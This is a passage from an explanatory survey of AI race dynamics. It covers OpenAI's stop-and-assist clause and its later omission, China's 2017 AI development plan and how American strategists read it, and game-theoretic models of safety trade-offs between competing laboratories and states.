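A two-year trigger also assumes that people can tell when a project has reached AGI. OpenAI defined AGI in the Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and people could argue for years about whether a system met this definition. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for a gradual transition to AGI through a series of ever more powerful systems. The more gradual the transition, the harder it is to say when one project is close enough to success that the others should stop.

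As OpenAI raised money, the question of what it owed its investors became more pressing. Under its Charter, OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" (the duty to put another party's interests first) is to humanity, but stopping work to help a competitor could cost shareholders a great deal. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, traced the company's finances in *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (Mint, 2026). OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and promised Microsoft a share of profits up to 100 times its initial investment. In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, as it did in October 2025. The nonprofit foundation now owns about a quarter of a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider society's interests as well as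 its shareholders'.

The corporation's board decides how to weigh those interests and could presumably still defend standing aside, though investors would have strong reasons to object. Ebrahim also found that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 no longer contained the word "safely" or a line about being "unconstrained" by the need for financial returns. In The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, he concluded that the company was putting profit above safety, though he noted that it still talked about safety in describing its mission. The change in wording is weak evidence of how the board would act, but the new ownership clearly made the promise harder to keep.

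### When companies can cooperate

In 2019 Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, worked out when companies have a reason to cooperate on safety. They cited the stop-and-assist clause as one response to a close race, but their own definition of cooperation was less drastic. A company cooperates if it keeps its spending on safety at an acceptable level, and it can still compete in everything else.

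Let p be the probability, in one company's eyes, that its rival will cooperate. The company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it alone defects (cuts safety) and d if both defect. It should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With the stag-hunt payoffs from the first section (a = 3, b = 0, c = 2, d = 1), the company needs p to be above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, where c = 4, no amount of trust is enough. Askell and colleagues derived five factors from this inequality:

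- High trust means a higher p. Companies can earn it by being open about their plans and actions. Trust also feeds on itself, in both directions, so it helps to forgive an occasional lapse.
- Shared upside means a higher a. Customers who pay more for safe products raise it, and so can joint research that benefits every company.
- Low exposure means a higher b, so that a company loses less when it is careful alone. Enmity makes this worse by raising the cost of losing to the rival.
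- Low advantage means a lower c. Fines and lawsuits reduce the gain from rushing past a careful rival, whereas a close race increases it.
- Shared downside means a lower d. If everyone expects to suffer when all of them cut safety, each has more reason to avoid that outcome.

In the stag hunt, cooperating is a company's better choice only if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above one half. That threshold falls to one third if the payoff for cooperating together rises from 3 to 4, or if the payoff for cooperating alone rises from 0 to 0.5. It also falls to one third if the payoff for defecting alone drops from 2 to 1, or if the payoff for defecting together drops from 1 to 0.5. Companies that don't trust each other much might therefore still cooperate if regulators or customers change the payoffs.

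Askell and colleagues recommended correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, working together on shared research problems, opening development to outside scrutiny and rewarding high safety standards, for instance with early access to new computing hardware. They suggested that companies open up in small steps, so that no company gains much by cheating at any one step. Companies would also have to respect competition law, which forbids rivals from colluding against their customers.

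Askell and colleagues' examples from other industries suggest that promises need some enforcement. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which most observers consider more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. Askell and colleagues suggested that this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and punish offenders. No such regulator enforced the Asilomar principles or OpenAI's Charter.

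Askell and colleagues thought that companies would find it harder to cooperate if AI improved very quickly, because a sudden leap by one of them could make the race a single round, with no later chance to punish cheating. OpenAI's clause was supposed to apply in this situation. They also conceded that their model was crude, because real companies can be more or less careful, might neglect safety without meaning to, and may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

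### "Our principles" and the missing clause

On 26 April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which sets out five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention the 2018 Charter or include the stop-and-assist clause, under which a rival's lead would lead OpenAI to stop. The nearest passage is a forecast that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The trigger is now an unsolved problem rather than a rival's lead, and the passage contains no promise that OpenAI will give up its place.

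The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website and still contained the clause in late June 2026. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) had published a policy agenda that described its work as guided by the five new principles. Altman's post still lacked the clause in late August.

Altman explained only in general terms that OpenAI had become "a much larger force in the world" and had to be ready to change its positions as it learned. He promised openness about "when, how, and why" its principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving out this one. He considered OpenAI's nervousness about releasing its language model GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect. Askell and colleagues had cited the gradual release of GPT-2 as an experiment in responsible publication.

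Critics had other explanations. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, read the new text as meaning that OpenAI would no longer step aside, and mentioned its competition with Anthropic, by then valued at about as much as OpenAI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* argued that the principles double as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. Altman offered a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and the public having access to it, which leaves out a market of many competing providers and allows OpenAI to remain central. In *Their principles*, the blogger caput wrote that OpenAI had once "promised to lose on purpose" and called the missing passage the "merge clause".

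OpenAI had left the clause on its website, so the same blogger exaggerated in calling it "gone". But such a promise reduces danger only if rivals rely on it, and they have less reason to do so when the company omits it from a statement of what guides its work. The omission may be due to commercial rivalry or to the difficulty of applying the clause to a gradual race among several laboratories, but Altman's text doesn't show which.

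OpenAI has since put more weight on promises that all the leading laboratories would make together. In November 2025, some months after the company revised its own safety framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), its *AI progress and recommendations* called for shared safety principles. On 30 November 2026, hours after Anthropic's chief executive proposed laws on the pace of AI development, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

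According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Brockman also asked other leading developers to promise never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. They argued for common standards by citing OpenAI's experience. The company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which weakened its competitive position, and it could not tell whether other laboratories followed comparable rules. Askell and colleagues called this problem exposure, and a standard that applied to everyone would reduce it. But InfoCom reported that the proposal did not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, even though Altman and Brockman wrote that countries had a growing security stake in the most capable systems.

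## China's 2017 AI plan and how AI risk strategists read it

On 20 July 2017, six months after the Asilomar conference, China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals up to 2030. The plan persuaded many Americans that an AI race with China was under way. Four China specialists, Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, translated all of it into English within two weeks, as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

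The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to take the strategic initiative in it. It said China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, but acknowledged that the country lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips and had far too few top researchers.

### The targets

| Year | What China should achieve | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
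|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with the advanced countries | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies and applications leading the world | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications, with China as the world's "primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

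The 2030 target for the core industry was worth about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates, and reaching it from the 2020 target would take growth of about 21 percent a year. The targets for related industries are roughly seven to twelve times as large as the core targets for the same years, so the State Council evidently expected most of the money to come from using AI in factories, farms, hospitals and city governments.

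The best-known phrase in the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) is less definite in Chinese than in English. The word translated as "primary" is 主要, which can mean "major" as well as "main". Chinese also has no articles, so the phrase could be read as "a major AI innovation centre". The goal of world-leading theory, technology and applications is clear enough in both languages.

### Who was to do the work

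The State Council wanted the market to dominate. Companies were to choose the technical approaches and play the main role in setting product standards, while the government handled planning and regulation and paid for some basic research. Banks, venture capital funds and the companies themselves were supposed to supply much of the remaining funding. The plan also encouraged Chinese firms to buy or invest in companies abroad, and foreign firms to open laboratories in China.

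The plan also called for regions with a good base in AI to run pilot projects and try out new rules, and for cities to build industrial parks and cheap shared workspaces for start-ups. This gave hundreds of local officials a reason to label their existing work as AI.

The plan did include a national research project. The State Council proposed a large new programme on AI theory and common technologies, with existing programmes in chips, brain science, quantum computing and robotics grouped around it. It praised the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, and called for civilian advances to reach the armed forces quickly, for use in command decisions, war-gaming and equipment. The new programme ranged from self-driving vehicles to swarms of cooperating machines and did not aim to build any single system, though an American official looking for a Chinese Manhattan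 Project could start from these parts of the plan.

Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. After the government released its 2017 plan, ministries began turning it into narrower ones. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020, which DigiChina's *Translation* gives in English.

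### Safety, law and general AI

Safety is a larger part of the plan than its reputation suggests. The State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". By 2025, it wanted China to have its first AI laws and the ability to assess and control the technology's security risks. It called for research on who is liable when an AI system does harm, rules that make decisions traceable, and a code of conduct for designers. Regulators were to hold designers accountable and supervise how people use the products. Self-driving cars and service robots would get rules first.

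Most of the dangers described in the plan were social, involving jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. China also promised in the plan to work with other countries on shared problems, including safety supervision and 机器人异化, which the translators render as "robot alienation". That may refer to robots escaping human purposes, but the plan doesn't explain the phrase.

The Chinese term now used for AGI, 通用人工智能, appears once in the plan's Chinese text, in a box of research topics. There it describes data-driven mathematical models and theories, and the translators wrote "common AI". The term is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* explains, and it suggests a technology with many uses more than a single machine that matches a person. The plan's most ambitious line is in a passage on systems that combine people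 and machines, which says the systems' learning and thinking should "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The State Council listed this as one research goal among many and gave it no date.

The State Council's plan describes China competing with "the world's major developed countries" to gain industrial strength, improve public services and strengthen national security. It never names the United States, and it doesn't describe a race to AGI or mention superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or a lead that would let one country dominate the rest. It also doesn't treat safety as something that slows China down. In the terms of the race models, this is a competition with many prizes, in which a country that came second in 2030 would still have a large AI industry.

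### Schmidt's warning

Americans outside the AI risk field reacted first. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to the 2017 plan. That is about right for official Washington, although Tomasik had discussed a race between the US and China in 2013. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* comparing the contest to the space race.

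The most quoted reaction came from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Paul Scharre interviewed him on 13 November 2017, and CNAS published the transcript as *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). Schmidt said he had read the plan and found it "pretty simple": by 2020 China would have caught up, by 2025 it would be better than the United States, and by 2030 it would "dominate the industries of AI."

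Schmidt's version of the 2020 target is fair. For 2025, the State Council aimed to lead only in some technologies and applications. For 2030, "dominate" is Schmidt's word, though the plan does include the phrase "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". He presented the targets as the Chinese government's announcement, and his own forecast was milder. He expected the American lead to last about five more years, after which the two countries might be level, and he found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

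Eric Schmidt wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists, including Iranians. His model was the American response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, which led to the creation of NASA. He didn't mind whether fear or leadership produced the effort: "I don't care how we get there." Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) reported that he disliked the term "arms race", partly because AI is not simply a weapon. He and several politicians were still making the case in 2020, when Fortune wrote that they appeared to be stoking fears of Chinese dominance to get more public money for AI, and that Schmidt had a huge holding in Google's parent company.

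Two months before Schmidt's interview, Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania made a related argument in Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In late 2016 the Obama administration had published three reports predicting that AI would transform the economy and national security. Allen and Kania argued that China was now carrying out much the same strategy while the new administration in Washington neglected it. If they were right, China's plan was more a sign that two governments had reached the same conclusion about a useful technology than a declaration of hostility. That can still contribute to a race, since each government may treat the other's interest as confirmation of its own.

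### An "AGI Manhattan Project"

Schmidt was talking about industries and armies. According to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, summarized in Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Sam Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials from 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he answered, "I've heard things."

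An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Nobody else has produced any, and the published plan does not support the claim, since it left technical choices to companies and mentioned general AI once. The agencies could still miss a secret project, as James Miller's fictional president feared.

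The same investigation describes an idea discussed inside OpenAI in 2017 called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, the company's ethics adviser, had suggested an international body to prevent something like a nuclear arms race. According to Landymore, Greg Brockman instead mused about playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the scheme as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". Each government would pay because it feared the others would. OpenAI dropped the idea months later, after employees threatened to quit.

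Race models usually take the racers' payoffs and beliefs as given. Under the countries plan, a company would have created them for profit. Altman's Manhattan Project claim, whether or not he believed it, would have had a similar effect on one government. A few months later, OpenAI published its Charter, which included the stop-and-assist clause.

### Why one document served both sides

The plan's translators disagreed about how to read it. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Creemers calls the plan "not a moonshot". He argues that putting a person on the Moon was one clear objective, whereas the plan is a wish list with little on how to achieve its goals except by spending money. He also says officials included some phrases only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. He thinks it is a mistake to read the plan as a ploy for world domination, because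 its drafters were mainly worried about problems at home, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population.

Triolo and Webster thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, was protecting its own interests by tying AI to nearly every other programme it ran. They doubted that officials would lead the field when private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They also questioned what leading in AI would mean, since software that is excellent at Chinese may be of little use in other languages.

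In the same brief, Kania emphasised the plan's detail, funding and military side. She thought China might lead the world in AI, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process."

These readings are largely compatible. Chinese plans of this kind combine the goals of many offices, so readers can find national ambition in them as well as provisions on hospitals, traffic control and ethics codes. Creemers himself warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork, because its drafters had spent political capital on it and considerable resources would follow. Its dates also made it easy to quote, since "world leader by 2030" fits into a speech better than a list of research topics.

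The word "AI" also covered both ordinary AI and superintelligence. Someone who expected AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, could read the plan as industrial policy with some military uses. Someone who expected a sudden leap to superintelligence could reason that whoever leads in ordinary AI will be best placed to make the leap, whatever Beijing intended, so it hardly matters that the State Council didn't mention AGI. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes a sudden leap, and the plan is not evidence that one will happen.

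### Three responses from AI risk research

In three works published in 2018, several researchers who were concerned about extreme risks from AI argued that the alarm was itself becoming dangerous.

The longest of these analyses was *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) by Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It compared the plan with earlier Chinese technology policies and tested common beliefs about it. Ding found that ministries, companies, universities and local governments pursued their own interests under a general direction from Beijing, contrary to the belief that a single authority directed Chinese AI. He also disputed the belief that nobody in China discussed AI safety, pointing to a book from the research institute of the internet company Tencent that discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for strong regulation.

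To test the belief that China was winning, Ding built an AI Potential Index, which combines rough measures of four things a country needs for AI: hardware, data, research and a commercial AI industry. The measures include a country's share of the world's semiconductor production, AI experts and AI companies. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China was ahead only in access to data, and weakest in hardware.

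The index is crude, and Ding used whatever measures were available. For example, it uses the number of mobile phone users as a stand-in for data, which is weak evidence of whether anyone can train a good model on what they type. It also measures the size of a national AI sector rather than closeness to AGI, and one well-funded laboratory could be far ahead in a country with a modest score. Still, a two-to-one gap was hard to reconcile with predictions that China would overtake the United States within a few years, and sceptics could cite it against Schmidt's dates.

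Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, examined the language of an AI race instead. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race, of running one and of somebody winning it. Talk can crowd out the slow, open discussion that good AI policy needs, and it can set off a race that wasn't happening. An actual race adds the temptation to cut corners on safety, for which they drew on the 2013 model of competing teams, and a greater risk of conflict between states. If somebody wins, they might hold far too much power.

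The stag hunt from the first section shows how the first danger can turn into the second. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival will be careful. Its average payoff is then 1.8 for being careful and 1.6 for being fast. If speeches about the enemy's plans lower its estimate to 40 percent, the payoffs become 1.2 and 1.4, and it rushes even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed. The warning about rhetoric is therefore most persuasive to people who think the race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

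Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed describing AI as a shared project for the common good. A strategist who believed the other side really was racing would find this proposal inadequate. The two accepted that competition was already real in places, such as among companies recruiting researchers. Their worry resembled Tomasik's in 2013, when he hesitated to publish on AI races at all.

Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Ding brought the argument to a foreign policy audience in *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (2018), a *Foreign Affairs* essay prompted by Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*. They objected to treating AI as a zero-sum contest, in which any gain for China is a loss for the United States. American and Chinese researchers wrote papers together, used the same open software and moved between the two countries, and consumers in one could benefit from products invented in the other. Measures meant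 to hurt China, such as keeping out its students, could therefore also damage American research. In the models' terms, they were arguing that enmity was much lower than the arms-race language implied. Their argument is persuasive for translation software and medical imaging, but less so for military systems or the decisive advantage that worried Shulman and Armstrong, where one side's gain might be the other's loss.

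### Learning about China

The debate showed how few people working on AI risk could read a Chinese policy document. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, supplied much of the field's money and many of its recruits, and some of its members tried to change this. Ding started *ChinAI*, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing about AI. Toner spent part of 2018 in Beijing studying the language and the local AI industry, and in 2019 she helped start a research centre in Washington that employed Chinese speakers to study Chinese technology. Around the same time, 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, began advising some of its readers to become specialists on China.

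The effective altruism movement was more hesitant about recruiting inside China. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), Benjamin Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours, argued that a poor first translation or careless publicity could leave a bad impression that would be hard to undo. He preferred to start with personal contact and people who knew the country well. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, later became one of the main channels between Chinese and Western specialists.

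In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with several universities and companies, issued the Beijing AI Principles. They call for international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and for continued research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, two subjects the State Council's plan had left out.

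## Models with nations as the racers, 2018 to 2023

Ding's study came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which in the same year published *AI Governance* by the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018), a list of questions that later race models tried to answer. Dafoe asked how the world could get through the arrival of advanced AI without an extreme disaster. He worried about war between great powers, dictatorships that surveillance makes impossible to overthrow, and superhuman systems with the wrong values. He thought the last danger would be much greater if laboratories and countries were racing. In a 2017 talk in Boston, he had already called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy".

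Dafoe expected that governments might try to control AI research, and close it to outsiders, if they came to see general AI as a critical military or economic asset. Security concerns would then probably outweigh commercial ones. He asked what difference it makes if the leading team is a state or has state support, how sure a leader can be about its rivals' progress, and whether allied states could hold a lead together. He also asked whether a race is always more dangerous when the leader's margin is smaller. If it is, leaders have a safety reason to stop their discoveries from spreading.

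Over the next five years, Dafoe, Robert Trager of UCLA, and several colleagues built models that address some of these questions.

### A race that luck can decide

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of the 2013 model but made the racers two states. As in that model, each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety, s, and the winner's safety determines the chance of disaster. They write enmity as η instead of e.

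They changed the rule for who wins. In 2013 the highest score always won. In the new model, state 1 wins with probability

P = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)],

where exp(z) means 2.718 raised to the power z, and m is decisiveness. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A state that leads by 0.2 in performance wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the rule becomes the one from 2013.

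Emery-Xu and colleagues take a low m to mean that nobody knows which approach will work, and a high m to mean that the path is clear. Early in the Second World War, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long a bomb would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of American economic output in 1944.

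A higher m usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then does more to improve the odds. The payoffs show this most simply for two states that know they are exactly level. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by εm/4. Winning instead of letting the rival win is worth ηs. The cut also costs ε/2, since the state would have won half the time anyway. Gain and cost are equal when

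s = 2 / (mη),

up to the maximum of 1. With η = 1, both states choose complete safety when m is 2, a safety of one third when m is 6 and only one tenth when m is 20.

### What rivals learn about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public has two opposing effects. Some pairs of states learn that they are far apart and compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to win even by being reckless and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. Other pairs learn that they are close, and both states cut safety sharply.

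Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, m. When m is high, a close race is so dangerous that states are safer not knowing they are in one. As m falls, evenly matched rivals quickly become more careful, as the formula above shows. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because a weak state can't tell whether its rival is out of reach, so it keeps taking risks. Public information is therefore less risky than private information unless decisiveness is high. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information becomes the riskier of the two when m rises above 6.

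This corrects one part of the 2013 finding that more information makes a race more dangerous. Racers who know no one's capabilities, including their own, are still at least as safe as racers who know only their own. But Armstrong and colleagues had also found that bitter enemies are safer knowing only their own capabilities than knowing everyone's, and that result depends on luck playing almost no part in the race. In the newer model, public information can be safer even when enmity is high.

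Openness can also add little risk at the other extreme, where decisiveness is unlimited. The 2013 formulas describe this case, and they give a risk of about 49 percent under both private and public information when µ = 1.44 and enmity is 0.9.

This suggests that states should be open while the path to a technology is unclear and more guarded near the end. The advice is hard to apply because the model assumes that both states know m. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut corners if it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, even if it doesn't believe so itself.

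They illustrate the effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" but gave no proof. American planners believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Under the model, the Americans might have stayed out of the race if the Soviet Union had really been far ahead and proved it. By contrast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly when the two countries were nearly level, and the Americans put up their own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model only loosely. The missile build-up was dangerous mainly because of the number of missiles, which makes it more like an ordinary arms race.

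Two of the model's extensions matter for nations. In one, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, as it might if both countries deploy their systems. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its own caution reduces only part of the risk. Suppose that µ and enmity are both 1, the better performer always wins, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. If safety depends equally on winner and loser, rather than on the winner alone, each state's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

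The other extension assumes that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. Under this assumption, a democracy takes more risks when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The evidence for the assumption is how governments treat casualties in war, which may be a poor guide to how they would treat a risk to their whole population.

### When a laggard gambles

Like the 2013 model, this one lets each racer move only once, so nobody can wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models two states that learn over time. Each state's knowledge rises through three levels at random. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the top level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe. The payoffs are 0 for winning,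 −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, with enmity e below 1.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows when a laggard would gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys a crude version now, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 70 percent chance of losing. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e. Waiting is therefore worth −e and gambling −0.1 − 0.7e, so gambling is better if e is above one third. If the crude version had only a 2 percent chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, e would have to be above 0.83.

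If this laggard catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better, with a smaller chance of disaster, and it can hope to reach the safe version first. The shared risk can therefore fall when the gap closes. Stafford and colleagues find that this happens when enmity is high and the laggard's crude technology has a fair chance of working. When enmity is moderate or the crude technology is poor, the laggard deploys only once it has caught up, so closing the gap adds to the danger. If enmity and the crude technology's chance of working are both very low, nobody deploys anything until it is safe.

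To answer Dafoe's question, then, a smaller lead is not always more dangerous. Evenly matched rivals behave worst in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where the only way to gain speed is to give up safety. In the draft, a state that catches up has also learned how to be safer. Which model fits AI better depends on whether the knowledge that makes a system powerful also helps to control it, which can't be determined from either model.

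Stafford and colleagues note that other countries might make the world safer by helping either a reckless laggard catch up or the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against taking this too literally and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Of the factors they studied, only enmity never made the race safer when it rose.

They also found that safety research can backfire through risk compensation, in which states respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each deployment has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither does. Reducing that chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. A large enough improvement still helps, and small ones are more likely to help when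 enmity is high, because the states would have taken the risk anyway.

Stafford and colleagues use autonomous weapons as a practical example. Major militaries have held back from fully autonomous robots for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might end their restraint. The researchers suggest that it might sometimes be better to wait to share safety results until the work is advanced enough to reduce the danger substantially.

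### Buying restraint with knowledge

A leader could also try to persuade the laggard to stop. In another draft, *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager named this idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. In their model, two states do AI research that yields useful discoveries, occasional accidents that hurt both, and eventually a breakthrough that gives the winner a lasting advantage. The laggard agrees to stop its research, and in return the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the terms, the race resumes permanently.

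The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research. Accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting.

Whether the leader and the laggard can make a deal depends on the size of the gap between them, in what Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. When ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, a laggard keeps researching however far behind it is. The leader will share only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, and the laggard will stop only if it is too far behind to prefer racing. In one of their examples, a deal is possible when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more the leader prefers not to share. If losing the race is only a quarter as harmful, no gap allows a deal, because the leader has too little to fear.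 But when ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up.

Paying a laggard to stay out of the race can work less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays, the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, since the laggard can take it and go on racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader cheats. Stafford and Trager found cases in which only payments work, but not among those with rapid discoveries and a distant breakthrough.

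They also tested versions in which one side couldn't check the other's work. Some deals survived when the laggard could research in secret, because accidents might expose the work and because free technology was worth more to the laggard than a slim chance of winning. If the leader could hide its discoveries, it could promise to share technology on a fixed schedule.

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected that they were getting nothing in return, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that at least one historian denies that the treaty was a trade, and that some studies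 link civilian help to more attempts to build a bomb.

A bargain over AI would require more trust from the laggard. The treaty commits the nuclear powers to disarm eventually, but the model sets no limits on how the leader uses its breakthrough. A lagging government that expected the breakthrough to bring a decisive strategic advantage would have to trust its rival with that power, and would probably want guarantees like those that later treaty proposals tried to provide.

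### Five laboratories or two states

Replacing laboratories with hostile states might seem bound to make a race model more alarming, but states are also fewer. The 2013 formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| What the racers know | Five laboratories, enmity 0.5 | Two states, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only their own | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's | 0.67 | 0.67 |

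If two racers replaced the five laboratories and enmity stayed at 0.5, the risks would fall to 0, 0.56 and 0.42. Raising enmity to 1 reverses most of that drop, so having fewer racers roughly offsets the greater hostility. When µ is 2, the risks are somewhat lower for the states, at 0, 0.33 and 0.42, than for the laboratories, at 0.20, 0.44 and 0.45.

Replacing teams with nations is therefore not by itself a reason to predict more danger. The enmity values are invented, and the calculation holds µ constant even though a government's budget might change it. The calculation also leaves out war, a danger only states bring.

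### What a single national racer hides

The calculation treats each country as one racer with one level of safety. If three American and two Chinese laboratories kept competing with one another, and each feared losing as much as its government did, there would be five racers with enmity 1, and the risks would be 0.80, 0.83 and 0.83.

Little in the equations is specific to states. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), which contains an earlier version of the model, has "firms or states" competing to build transformative AI. The published article keeps the same basic set-up, but has two states competing to build a military technology. The choice of racers was more definite by 2025, when *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers that Perry World House commissioned with RAND, predicted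 that the race between the United States and China in particular would intensify.

Stafford and Trager argue that countries can be treated as racers because governments can restrict exports, nationalise important technology or put informal pressure on companies, so it makes sense to say that one country's access to AI is ahead of another's. But a government with access to its companies' best systems doesn't necessarily control how carefully the companies build them, and two laboratories in the same country can still cut corners to beat each other.

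Other researchers continued to model competition among developers. Han and colleagues (2020) studied firms and regulators using an evolutionary approach, in which successful behaviors spread through a population. Stafford and Trager object that this approach leaves out developers' strategic choices and assumes that competition can eliminate unsafe developers. In their own model, an accident also harms those who did not cause it.

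Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri studied a race within one country and found that government purchasing and taxes on development could encourage cooperation and reduce risk. Emery and colleagues noted that such tools depend on the whole race taking place within a single state. A government can tax, regulate or merge its own laboratories without a treaty, but it may not want to slow them down if it fears that a rival country is close behind.

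## Compute research and the October 2022 chip export controls

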